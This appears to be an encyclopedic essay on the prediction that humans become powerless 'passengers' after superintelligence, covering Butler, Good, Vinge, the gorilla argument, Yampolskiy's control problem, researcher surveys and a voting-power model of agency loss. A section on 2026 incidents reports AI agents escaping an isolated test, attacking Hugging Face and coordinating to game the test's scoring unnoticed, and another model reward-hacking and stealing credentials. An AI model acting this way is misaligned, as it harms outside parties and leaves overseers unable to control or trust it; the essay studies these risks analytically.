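# Humans as Passengers in Evolution after Superintelligence

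## The claim that humans would become passengers

The passenger claim is the prediction that once machines become far more intelligent than people, humanity will survive, but what people want and decide will no longer affect where civilisation goes. Machines, or an economy and a state that machines run, will determine that instead. People may live long and comfortable lives, but they will be like passengers on a train, who may be well looked after but have no access to the controls. Versions of the idea go back at least to a newspaper letter of 1863.

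The claim has three parts: people survive, history continues, and something other than people decides its direction. People have never fully controlled that direction, since wars, epidemics and market crashes have taken whole societies where no one meant to go. The claim therefore needs a comparison with the present, in which human decisions do change things on a large scale, whether people make them singly or through governments, firms and movements. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives such a baseline: humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat", setting its goals and achieving them, even if people believed that many of those goals came from a divine order. Readers who doubt that humanity ever had this much control will find the claim less alarming, because they see less control to lose.

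Passengers lack agency, the ability to form aims, choose among real alternatives and change what happens by choosing. An individual exercises agency when she picks a career that shapes her life, as does a group when a parliament passes a law that changes the country. People could keep a good deal of individual agency, choosing where to live, whom to marry and what to study, even if no human vote, strike or law still changed the general course of events. The passenger claim is mainly about losing this collective agency. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage that combines the two kinds, warning that people may lose the ability to shape their lives "in cohort with other humans".

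### Extinction, takeover and rule by owners

Three other predictions resemble this one. One is human extinction, in which history may well continue without humans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a line from the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others: "Earth-born civilization has a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us."

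In a takeover, machines seize control against human will. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes a 1970 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good described one. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were paid well, later replace them with robots, and eventually have its opponents imprisoned or executed. People who lived through such a takeover would be passengers afterwards, but humans could also become passengers without any seizure of control.

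If a few people ruled, humans would still steer, though most would have no say. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a state that alone has superintelligence and so gains a "strategic monopoly" on power, leaving the fate of its rivals subject to its will. Nearly everyone alive might feel like a passenger, but humanity as a whole would not be one, because the rulers would be people, who might change their minds or lose power to other people.

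It can be hard to tell whether people are passengers or still in control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. A tiny fraction of people still matter economically because they own robots, in places where the law still lets humans own machines more intelligent than themselves. Share prices come to depend mostly on industries in which robots serve robots, and people become a minority of the electorate. The robot owners have an income, but it is much less clear that they have control.

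### Superintelligence, explosion and singularity

Hendrycks et al. define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it excels at only one task.

Many writers expect superintelligence to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at designing AI to speed up its own improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe human-level AI leading fairly rapidly to systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole", and they treat "technological singularity" as another name for this process. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, used it more broadly. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he describes the singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing ways of understanding the world stop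 working. He thought this could happen in four ways: through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up", through people merging closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or through biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge also traced the term back to John von Neumann, who according to a colleague had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant the acceleration of ordinary technology rather than the creation of superhuman minds.

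*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example of an intelligence explosion in which developers run 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. In principle, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. The paper assumes a much smaller effect, a tenfold speed-up of the whole field, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which AI that can accelerate research drives a century of technological progress in a few years. Both estimates are conditional on machines being able to do the research. The passenger claim does not depend on either, since people could also lose their influence slowly to machines that improve at an ordinary rate.

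### Three meanings of evolution

Much of this literature uses the word "evolution" for three different processes. Biological evolution is change in inherited traits over generations. Natural selection drives much of it, as variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common without anyone intending it. Cultural evolution is change in what people pass on by teaching and imitation, such as languages, tools, laws and religions. People take part in it by making and choosing these things, so they could become passengers in it even if their genes stayed the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a scenario in which machine persuasion is strong enough to turn humans into "passive consumers of culture rather than active participants in its creation and evolution".

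The deliberate design of successors differs from both because somebody decides what the next system should be able to do, builds it and tests it. The economist Robin Hanson, in an interview published by Info-Tech Research Group, argues for thinking of AI systems as humanity's descendants. The term conveys that one generation follows another, but it describes less well how AI systems are made. Parents do not pick their children's genes, whereas developers try to pick an AI system's traits, with mixed success, and could decline to build it.

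The processes also run at very different speeds. Vinge observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while people can run "what-if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran these simulations faster still would gain a similar lead over people. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) adds that much human skill is tacit and disappears with the person who had it, whereas developers can copy what one AI model has learned to others at once.

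### From Butler to Vinge

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He applied the reasoning of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He concluded that people were building their own successors in "the supremacy of the earth".

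Butler's account of life after machines become dominant already contains the passenger claim. People would be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". They would continue to exist and even improve, and would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state. Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build them. He recognized that this reason would disappear if machines could one day reproduce without help, though he treated that prospect as a joke about courtship between steam engines. His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine and saying that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2025) recounts how a society in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) follows this advice and gets rid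 of every device less than 271 years old.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the subject in a 1951 lecture excerpted in lukeprog's timeline. He thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and he concluded that people should at some stage expect them to take control, citing *Erewhon* for the idea. In a radio talk that year, quoted by Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he considered a milder case. People might keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, but even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Humanity could thus keep control but lose its rank. According to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), Turing called the prospect "remote" but not "astronomically remote", and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

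In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave an argument for this expectation. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, on the condition that it was "docile enough" to explain how they could stay in control of it.

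Writers who quote the passage usually leave out the condition, as an article on Gizmodo complains. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building the machine early. These omissions matter because Good was recommending the machine and thought people could stay in charge of it. But the condition is odd because it assumes that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it. Their authority would then rest on the machine's own advice, which they would be in a poor position to check. By 1970, when Good wrote about the power switch, he had concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's motivation, just as they should with politicians.

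The argument also has a gap, because each machine could design a better one without the improvements being large or fast. If the first redesign adds ten units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twenty. Vinge described a future roughly like this, in which hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because no one can automate the design work, and the runaway never starts. Good was also wrong about the date, since he thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

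Good worried about the machine's character, while Cade, in a 1966 text quoted in Lukeprog's timeline, worried about governments. Cade expected any nation that built a superhuman machine to use it for major policy decisions. In this account, limiting the machine's information would spoil its advice, but giving it everything would amount to surrendering control of the nation to its judgment, even if the machine did not seek power. Other countries would have to do the same or submit to those that had.

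In 1993 Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that Good had avoided the consequences of his idea. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". The comparison is limited because rabbits did not design people and had no say in what people would want. Vinge partly conceded this when he wrote that humans, as "the initiators", have some freedom to set the starting conditions, and he hoped that amplifying human intelligence might widen the options. Even in his best case, people who stay as they are would be passengers. They would be treated benignly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", in which case some would wrongly believe they were in control.

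The inventor Ray Kurzweil repeated the central point in 2005, predicting that technical progress will become so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it" (quoted in *The human biological advantage over AI*, 2025). His prediction covers only "unenhanced" intelligence, so people who enhance their own minds might still keep pace.

### Tallinn's stairway

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, placed the end of human control within the history of life. He presented his "Intelligence Stairway" in a lecture in Cambridge on 1 February 2012, which Loveless (2012) summarises in *The Intelligence Stairway*. Each step is an agent that controls the Earth's future and creates the agent that supersedes it. The first is self-replicating genetic material. Evolution acts on it and produces *Homo sapiens*, which Loveless counts as the third step, apparently taking evolution itself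 as the second. Human-driven technology then replaces evolution as the main force shaping the future. Tallinn expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would come soon, followed by an intelligence explosion and the end of human control.

Two weeks later he gave the talk again in Vancouver. His abstract in *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (Tallinn, 2012) describes the steps in terms of optimisation, the power to push the world toward some outcomes over others. Evolution, a set of competing processes that favoured whatever replicated best, was the strongest optimiser on Earth for about four billion years. Human technology then became a stronger one, a change Tallinn called a phase transition. He asked whether computers smarter than their makers could cause another.

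The stairway is an analogy based on very few cases, and it uses "agent" loosely. Genes and natural selection have no aims, so only the last step would involve a creator that knows what it is making. Humans would therefore have a chance to influence the outcome, as Tallinn also thought. He proposed either building AI that collaborates with people (the "Friendly AI" approach) or confining AI systems to narrow domains. He considered the second option more practical, and it would need a safety protocol for developers. He thought the most likely danger was an accident in which AGI emerged from a bug in someone's program.

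Loveless reports Tallinn as saying that once a machine takes control of its own destiny, an ecological catastrophe is almost inevitable, and the lecture's subtitle was "why the future might not need us". Yet the earlier steps of the stairway fit the passenger claim better than they fit extinction. Genes have kept replicating under natural selection since people began to reshape the planet, but neither genes nor selection has much to do with where cities stand or what crops grow. Humans might be easier to do without than genes have been, though, because machines are not made with people in the way that people are made with genes.

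### The passenger image

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, uses the word "passengers" to describe a loss of control that nobody intends. In its account, firms that decline to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that do, and once machine-run operations set the pace, keeping up takes more AI. The systems begin with emails and administrative work, go on to run projects and whole departments, and end up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow. Meanwhile people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and come to depend on the systems so heavily that switching them off would cut off their own livelihoods. The paper describes the result: "Over time, people become passengers in an autonomous economy that eludes human management." Governments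 face the same pressure with their armed forces, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it.

This account differs from Good's scheming machine because every step is a sensible decision by somebody. Other writers call such a process gradual disempowerment. The passage is weak evidence, since it gives a plausible order of events but doesn't measure how far any of them has gone. The idea is also older than this wording. *On Controllability of AI* reproduces an earlier text whose author denied that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it. The author expected people to drift into dependence, accepting machine decisions because they bring better results, until they have "no practical choice" left.

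The comparison of humanity to passengers predates 2025. In a *New York Times* article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) compared some sceptics within AI research to a bus driver who heads for a cliff at full speed with all of humanity aboard and promises that the fuel will run out first. He was attacking the argument that AI needs no precautions because superintelligence will never arrive. Russell's bus has a human driver, whereas the economy in *Superintelligence Strategy* may keep moving with no driver at all.

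As of October 2026, Vinge's window has about four years left. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the most advanced AI systems, without safeguards against biological weapons, already exceeded expert-level performance on many virology benchmarks, and that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. They still classed the use of AI in AI research as assistance to people, and reserved the term "intelligence recursion" for research that machines carry out entirely on their own. These figures are from 2025 and may be out of date, since the field changes quickly. They also measure skill and spending, not who decides what virology is for, and people can go on deciding that even when a system outscores virologists on a test.

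## Whether a less intelligent party can steer a more intelligent one

If people go on deciding what virology is for while machines do the virology, they will be steering something that is better at the work than they are. A well-known argument holds that this cannot last once machines are better at nearly everything:

1. Humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will one day exceed humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans exceed other animals.
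3. A lead of that size gives the same kind of power to whoever holds it.
4. The fate of humanity will therefore depend on what machines choose.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans alongside superintelligent machines to gorillas alongside humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on human decisions than on their own actions. Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). *On Controllability of AI* quotes his description of the problem as whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. The comparison fits the passenger claim as well as it fits extinction, because even if wardens protect the gorillas in a reserve, the gorillas have no say in where its border runs.

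Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that there are very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. In September 2026 he told the BBC that "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Speed could widen the gap even if machines thought no better than people. If a company's board meets once a week, a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would have about 19 years of thinking time between meetings. If a person can check a piece of work in a tenth of the time they would take to produce it, each hour of the machine's output would take 100 hours to check, so the board would have to look at samples or let other machines do the checking.

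A machine that thinks very fast would not speed up the rest of the world. Cell cultures would still grow and concrete would still set at the usual rate, and a machine that needed a signature before acting would have to wait for it, however much it thought in the meantime. People could therefore keep up with a very fast machine by requiring approval at fixed points, but they would give up much of the benefit of its speed.

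### Intelligence, power and ambition

The history of humans and gorillas does not show that intelligence alone gave humans power. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and was no great threat to gorillas for most of that time. Humans became a threat as they cooperated and taught one another, building up tools, weapons, crops and institutions. A person alone in a forest without tools has no power over the gorillas there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats resources and coordination as separate matters in a chapter on why intelligence alone is not enough.

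Machines would not have to repeat this long history, though, because developers train them on what people have written and connect them to working businesses. Hinton thinks that an advanced system could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people", without needing a body. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, describes a less dramatic route. As AI automates more of the economy and society, he says, "we are handing over more and more power to it". On this view, machines would not need to use their intelligence to gain power, because people are giving it to them.

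Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, objects that the argument confuses intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and that engineers don't need to build this drive into machines. The most intelligent people also probably don't usually run countries.

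The standard reply is that a machine may seek resources without wanting to dominate, because most tasks are easier with more resources. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a warning that superintelligent systems could be very good at acquiring resources that people want for other purposes. LeCun is probably right that ambition does not come with intelligence, but the machine in Cade's account would gain control of a nation's policy without seeking power.

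Developers train AI systems and can test them before release, whereas gorillas, like Vinge's rabbits, had no hand in designing humans. This gives humans an advantage, though they are not yet very good at using it. How much it helps depends on how well developers can predict what training will produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, argue that engineers "grow" neural networks and cannot read the networks' plans in advance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one, according to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

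### Whether machines will pull so far ahead

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that self-improvement would then produce the growth many writers expect, which would have to keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

This is a very strong assumption. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take 20. An intelligence explosion therefore usually means hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

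Growth of this kind tends to stop. Thorstad's example is a 1960 model of world population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which continued hyperbolic growth made the population infinite by 2026. Population grew quickly for much of the twentieth century, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because firms kept putting in more money and labour. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold over that period.

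The chip figure is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. An eighteen-fold increase in effort over about 21 doublings is roughly 14% more effort per doubling. If machines did the research, and each doubling of their ability increased total research effort by more than 14%, progress would speed up even as ideas became harder to find. But nobody knows whether intelligence behaves like chip capacity in this respect, or even how to measure a doubling of it.

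Machines might also have a reason not to create more powerful machines. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who points out that a machine with interests of its own would face a control problem if it switched on a more powerful machine. Any reason people have to hesitate before building something that could overpower them would also apply to the machine.

Thorstad says that advocates of an intelligence explosion owe strong evidence for an extraordinary claim and have not provided it, though he does not say that such an explosion is physically impossible. Some people who run AI research now take the possibility seriously. Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that results inside OpenAI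 had made him more confident that the present pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express. He has unusually good information, but outsiders cannot check the results his opinion relies on.

If Thorstad is right, the gorilla argument is weaker but does not fail. Machines that levelled off at a few times human ability would still be better than people at most of the work that goes into decisions. But the gap would open more slowly, so people would have longer to learn how to supervise machines while it was small.

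### How employers direct experts

People already direct others who know far more than they do. Patients choose their surgeons, shareholders dismiss chief executives, and voters replace governments whose economic policies they could not have written. Few of them can judge the expert's reasoning, so they rely on other experts for second opinions and on courts and licensing bodies to punish misconduct. They also rely on shared interests, since a pilot wants to land safely as much as the passengers do. And they can often judge the result without understanding the method, as passengers can tell whether a flight landed safely without knowing how to fly.

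Economists call the task of getting someone else to act in one's interest the principal–agent problem, and Gans treats the control of superintelligence as a version of it. He argues that a control problem arises when the human and the machine have different interests, the machine is more powerful than the human, and it wants more resources than are held by that human and everyone no stronger than them. Experts often have different interests from their employers, but an employer with the law on her side is usually more powerful. So a large gap in knowledge can exist without a matching gap in power, a possibility the gorilla argument leaves out.

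Whether these checks would work on superintelligence depends a good deal on how independent the checkers are. Suppose an owner cannot assess the design of a bridge, and any engineer has a one in ten chance of missing a fatal flaw. If she hires two engineers whose mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If the second engineer is a copy of the first, both will miss it one time in ten, so the second adds no protection. Once only machines can follow the work, machines will have to check it, and AI systems that one company has trained on the same data may be closer to copies than to independent engineers. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *On Controllability of AI*, thinks that several AI systems are harder to make safe than one.

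The other checks may weaken as well. Courts deter people by threatening their money and liberty, but it is unclear what would deter a machine. Surgeons and patients already share many interests, whereas developers would have to create the interests that a machine shares with people. Passengers know whether a flight was safe once it lands, but an education policy may take decades to show its effects, so voters could not quickly judge it by its results. A surgeon is better than her patient only at medicine, and he may be a lawyer who can sue her, but a superintelligence would be better than him in every field.

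The example of employers directing more intelligent employees refutes the general claim that the less intelligent cannot direct the more intelligent. For superintelligence, the example mostly shows that people would need machines that check each other without colluding, and the power to dismiss any of them.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the only exception he knew of to his own rule was a baby controlling its mother, and he proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. A baby gets its way by crying, because evolution has made the mother care. This is a better model for survival than for agency, since the baby does not decide where the family lives or what it spends its money on. Humans living under machines on these terms would be passengers, though perhaps much-loved ones. Babies also grow up, and it is not clear that unaugmented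 people could do anything similar.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He observes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem can be solved, and he concludes that it cannot. He focuses mainly on the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, because he expects progress to produce one eventually.

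Part of his argument is about what control means, which he illustrates with a person telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it looks for a safe place to stop. Under aligned control, it works out that the person probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest area. Under delegated control, it takes the person to a gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that exercise would do them good. As the car relies more on its own judgment, foolish orders can do less harm, but the person also decides less.

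Yampolskiy also argues that no machine can follow every order it might receive, because some orders, such as an order to disobey, are paradoxical. This is true but proves little, since no employee could follow that order either, and firms still direct their employees.

Nick Bostrom divides methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do, such as isolation and off switches, and those that shape its goals. He regards the limits as temporary at best and thinks developers would have to shape a machine's goals while designing it. Neither kind of method can guarantee safety, and Roman Yampolskiy considers anything short of a guarantee inadequate because, where the survival of humanity is concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This conclusion is doubtful, since a partial safeguard that cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% would be well worth having.

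The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's argument that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, which one counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a solution exists and that nobody will get around to finding it in time. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to doubt that people could ever guarantee control over a superintelligence, but people have often steered governments and armies despite never having guaranteed control over them.

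### Agents outside their authorised scope in 2026

In 2026 developers lost control of some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The best-documented case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of these agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them so that they could outwit it.

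The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know that this was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. It adds that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Financial Express describes an experiment in which a model learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward system during training. In later cyber tests, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its task. Those tests were controlled, whereas the OpenAI incident involved Hugging Face, a real company with no part in the experiment.

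The July attack shows that a leading developer can lose track of hundreds of its own agents, and that the agents can coordinate on something nobody asked them to do. This weakens the hope that machines will keep each other in check. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack and the researchers still did not know about it, so agents that share a developer and a task are a poor substitute for an outside auditor.

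The incident provides much less evidence about superintelligence. People discovered what the agents had done and investigated it, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI later backed a slower pace of development. A far more capable system might hide its actions better or resist correction, but the incident doesn't show whether it would. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better test result rather than power, which fits LeCun's view that intelligence does not bring ambition. It also fits his critics' view that a system can do serious harm in pursuit of an ordinary task. The agents escaped supervision without being far more intelligent than the people who ran them, so people can lose control of a system even without a large gap in ability. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but is worried about their successors.

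### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked how likely they thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The latest answers date from December 2024, though AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts had emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading venues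 in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

These numbers do not measure how likely researchers think it is that people will become passengers. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who answers 10% may be thinking almost entirely of one or the other. It also specifies "severe" disempowerment. Someone who expects people to live comfortably under machines that treat them well, but with no influence over anything important, might not consider this comparable to extinction and could answer zero.

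Wording has large effects in these surveys. In the latest one, the median date for an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, it was 2098, although the two events sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in the previous survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics in general that they underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

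Other groups give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on the subject, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. Forecasters in a tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

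Individual researchers have published much higher figures, though people who speak out are not a random sample of their field. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

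Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to work on AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% chose malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% chose the concentration of power, economic upheaval and the weakening of institutions. Fewer chose systems that pursue the wrong goals. The poll is small, but its respondents were more worried about how people and institutions will use AI that works as intended than about AI that defies people.

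## How people hand decisions to machines, and how the loss is measured

Even when AI works as intended, people can lose control of decisions by delegating them. Delegation means letting a machine make or prepare a decision that a person used to make. Most delegation does no harm, and few people miss planning their own route across an unfamiliar city. Gradual disempowerment would require many such steps to add up to a loss that nobody can undo. To find out whether that is happening, researchers need to define the loss and decide how to measure it.

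Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They note that no widely accepted measure exists. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. On a nine-member committee that decides by majority, any five members form one. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power, so a group of five is minimal and a group of six is not.

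Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to the deciding group and track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They argue that these measures suit many kinds of decision and could show whether the loss of human agency is speeding up.

### Three ways to lose a decision

The first of the model's three pathways is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. If a caseworker and her supervisor used to approve each benefit claim and a program now does, two people no longer take part in the decision. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues that even a perfectly clear explanation would not make up for this, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed" and the claimant has no one to confront. A right of appeal to a person would restore some of what the claimant lost, if that person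 had the time and authority to reverse the decision.

AI enfranchisement means that AI systems become members of the group that makes decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* proposes a legislature in which millions of personal AIs, each trained on one citizen's needs, beliefs and political preferences, debate and vote on laws. A citizen's AI could ask her to vote directly on the issues she cares about most. Since hardly anyone has time to read legislation, such a system might give ordinary people more influence than they have now.

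The effect of handing votes to AI proxies would depend on what the proxies did when they were unsure. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) simulated votes on American policy issues with two kinds of AI representative. Delegates copied how people would vote, while trustees weighed people's short-term and long-term interests. Trustees that gave more weight to the long term came closer to expert opinion on well-understood issues, but leaned more towards the AI model's default stance on topics without clear agreement. If millions of proxies ran on one model, they would all lean the same way on the questions that most divide people.

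The third pathway is agenda control, or power over which options reach the person who formally decides. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three. The machine has no vote, but people never hear about the options it leaves out.

### Voting power on a committee of nine

A small example shows how much influence people can lose while still holding most of the seats. On a nine-member committee that decides by majority, a member's vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. Those eight can vote in 256 ways, 70 of which are even splits, so if every combination is equally likely, her vote is decisive 27.3% of the time. Political scientists call this the Banzhaf measure of voting power.

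Now suppose that four seats go to machines that always vote together. For any one of the five humans, the other four humans and the machine bloc can vote in 32 ways. Her vote decides the outcome in only two of them, when the bloc votes one way and the other four humans all vote the other way. She is therefore decisive 6.25% of the time. The bloc is decisive unless all five humans agree, so it is decisive in 30 of the 32 ways they can vote, or 93.75% of the time.

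| Seats held by the machine bloc | Chance that a given human is decisive | Chance that the bloc is decisive | Can the humans win if they all agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3% | – | Yes |
| 2 | 23.4% | 54.7% | Yes |
| 3 | 15.6% | 78.1% | Yes |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% | Yes |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | No |

When the bloc has four seats, each human has lost more than three quarters of her original voting power, though five humans voting together still win every vote. The fifth seat reduces individual voting power only a little more, but after it the humans can no longer overrule the machines. Average individual voting power would therefore be a poor warning sign, since most of its decline comes before the point of no return.

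In their work for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. In the example, the committee's four machines don't have enough votes to win alone, so every decisive coalition already includes at least one human. The committee would therefore meet a minimum of one human even though the machine bloc got its way in nearly every divided vote.

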